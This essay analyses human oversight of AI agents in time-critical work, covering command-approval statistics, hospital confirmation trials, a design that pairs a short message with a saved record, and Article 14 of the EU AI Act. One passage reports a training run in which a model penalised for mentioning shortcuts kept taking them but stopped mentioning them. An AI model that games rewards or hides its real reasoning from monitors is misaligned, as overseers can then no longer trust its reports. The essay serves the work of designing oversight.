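Suppose that 1% of commands are dangerous (d = 0.01) and that people approve every safe one (s = 1), which is the most favourable case. If they also approve 86.4% of dangerous commands (a = 0.864), as in the test, 0.87% of approved commands are dangerous. If they approve 95% of dangerous commands (a = 0.95), as late in a session, the figure is 0.95%. Both figures are close to the original 1%, so an overseer who sees an approval in the log learns almost nothing about whether the command was safe.

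Adding human approval to an automated check didn't help much either. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands and missed 116. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 missed commands, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that the check blocked.

All this evidence comes from programming, where people have time to read. An operator with 20 seconds might attend more closely to a single alarming request, or might click faster. No comparable test with planted errors seems to exist for time-critical work.

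### A click, a repetition or a value from elsewhere

Doctors sometimes order a drug or test for the wrong patient because they have the wrong record open. In a randomised hospital trial, Adelman, Kalkut and Schechter (*Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, 2013) assigned staff to one of two forms of confirmation or to none. One group saw the patient's name, sex and age and clicked once to confirm. A second group had to type the patient's initials, sex and age before ordering anything. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, the click cut the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16% and the typing by 41%.

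The trial identified errors from orders that staff withdrew within ten minutes and then placed for another patient. Interviews confirmed that 76% of these were real mistakes. By definition, staff had caught them themselves, so the trial doesn't directly measure the errors that reached patients.

*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports a similar 35% fall during an eight-week project that required staff to retype patient details, though the project had no randomised comparison group. It also cites a study by Green and colleagues in which errors fell by 30% in the short term when staff had to wait 2.5 seconds before closing a confirmation box. Some of the benefit of retyping may therefore come simply from making people pause.

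Typing takes longer than clicking. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* gives 6.6 seconds per ordering session in the randomised trial and 6.2 in its own project, or 4.0 for staff who knew the system. Columbia University reports 58 wrong-patient orders per 100,000 at one large medical centre. At that rate, a 41% reduction prevents about 24 errors per 100,000 orders, and each prevented error takes up to 7.7 hours of typing. The actual time is lower because staff often place several orders in a session. Telephone readback of laboratory results took about six minutes per corrected error, mainly because errors there were far more common.

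An agent should therefore reserve the slower forms of confirmation for messages that are often wrong or that could do severe harm. Even then, some emergencies don't allow enough time for them. In the TCAS example, a 6.6-second delay would reduce vertical separation by 165 feet.

| Form of confirmation | What it can reveal | Best evidence | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | That someone responded | Wrong-patient orders fell 16%; 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command | Misreading, and wrong advice that nobody checks |
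| Spoken repetition | Misheard words and numbers | Callers corrected 29 errors in 822 laboratory calls | A wrong message, repeated correctly |
| Value from another source | A wrong patient, or data that disagree | Wrong-patient orders fell 41% when staff typed in details | Errors that both sources share |

These figures come from different tasks and measure different errors, so they can't be used to rank the three forms. No published experiment seems to have compared a click, a spoken repetition and an independently supplied value on the same messages. The hospital trial is also an imperfect test of independently supplied values, because staff might have copied the details from the record on the screen. A nurse who reads the patient's name and age from a wristband provides better evidence. Of the three forms, only an independent value is designed to reduce the earlier model's decision errors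 (q) as well as its transmission errors.

Safeguards that seem sensible can also fail. Experts once recommended that hospital software let staff open only one patient's record at a time. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* reports that a randomised trial and several other studies found no reduction in wrong-patient errors from this limit, which seemed to create new hazards as staff worked around it. The same could happen with an agent whose confirmations slow people down. Anthropic reports that 62% of its users have turned off at least some requests for permission to run commands.

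### A short message now and a full record for later

Operators need a message they can act on in seconds, while overseers need reasons and data. A two-layer design serves both, because the agent sends the operator a fixed message and saves a record that an overseer can study during a quiet period or after an incident.

For "Fastair 345, turn right immediately, heading 040", the record might contain:

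| Saved item | Use to an overseer |
|---|---|
| Radar and altitude data, with times | Shows whether the order fitted the facts |
| Other permitted messages and their probabilities | Shows whether the choice was close |
| Share of probability on permitted messages | Suggests that the agent would otherwise have written something else |
| Written reasoning | May show what the agent overlooked |
| Readback and the aircraft's track | Shows what the crew heard and did |

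An overseer could read all of an agent's short messages, but not all of the reasoning behind them. Suppose the agent sends 500 messages of 18 words each in a shift. At four words a second, an overseer could read them in less than 40 minutes. If the agent also wrote 750 words of reasoning for each message, reading the reasoning would take 26 hours. Software can select the cases in which the operator overrode the agent, a rule check failed or the probabilities were unusual. The overseer should also review a random sample, because the software will miss errors it wasn't designed to detect. If 5% of the agent's messages have a fault that the overseer can recognise, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one faulty message.

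The written reasoning is the weakest item in the record. A language model produces it the same way as any other text, and it may leave out what actually determined the answer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an example, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training by a shortcut that doesn't properly do the task. Google analysed a small training run, separate from any production model, that penalised signs of shortcuts in the model's written reasoning.

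Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. An overseer who counted the words would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. The share of shortcuts taken without being mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

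Suppose that one solution in ten takes a shortcut, and that an overseer sets aside every solution whose reasoning mentions one. Reasoning that mentions no shortcut was imperfect evidence even before the penalty took effect, since at the first rate 1.2% of the remaining solutions would still contain one. At the second rate, after the penalty took effect, that share would be about three times as high, at 3.9%.

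Google's result comes from one small run, and nobody knows how large the effect would be for an agent that advises pilots or nurses. But it suggests that developers using the two-layer design should use the reasoning to investigate problems and never train the model on how the reasoning looks. Penalizing worrying passages may make the record tidier but less informative.

Overseers can also test the agent's reasons without trusting its account of them. If the agent cites an aircraft on the left as its reason for a right turn, they can replay the saved data many times without that aircraft. If the agent still orders the turn in most replays, something else probably caused it. This test requires the developers to keep the exact version of the model and all of its inputs, and it works only for causes that somebody thinks of removing.

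### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require human oversight of some of these agents. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include certain safety components of products and listed uses such as prioritising emergency calls. People must be able to oversee these systems effectively while they are in use, with measures that suit each system's risks, autonomy and context (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as of 27 July 2026).

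The EU has postponed the duty's start date but has not changed the duty. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed on 8 July, amended the Act, but none of the 11 changes listed in *Digital Omnibus on AI* affects Article 14. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timetable last updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

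The precise duties for a cockpit agent will depend on separate aviation rules. Under the amendments quoted in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 14, "into account" when it makes certain aviation rules for AI safety components. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

Article 14 lists five things that the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

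| What people must be able to do | What a fixed message contributes |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Little; they need training, test results and live data |
| Remain aware that they may rely on it too much | Nothing by itself, and a command may increase reliance |
| Interpret its output correctly | A good deal, if they have learned the list |
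| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Little without other information and the authority to refuse |
| Stop it safely | Nothing; this needs a separate control |

A fixed message alone could not meet the oversight duty in Article 14. But the article doesn't require a written reason with every message, so an agent with a closed vocabulary could comply if its provider and user supplied the rest of what the duty requires. A record kept for later review would not be enough, because oversight has to be possible while the system is running. A supervisor who watches several agents live could provide some of that oversight, and the operator would need a way to refuse an order within the seconds available.

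The requirement on over-reliance is probably the hardest to satisfy in substance. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note that it obliges providers to enable awareness of the tendency to over-rely. Awareness may change little, because people can know they are inclined to click "approve" and still do it. A provider could offer stronger evidence by planting wrong messages in a simulator and reporting how many of those messages operators reject.

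No official standard yet describes what would be sufficient. Providers who follow a harmonised standard, one that the EU has formally recognised, are presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers. By October 2026, only one such standard for the high-risk rules had appeared, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.
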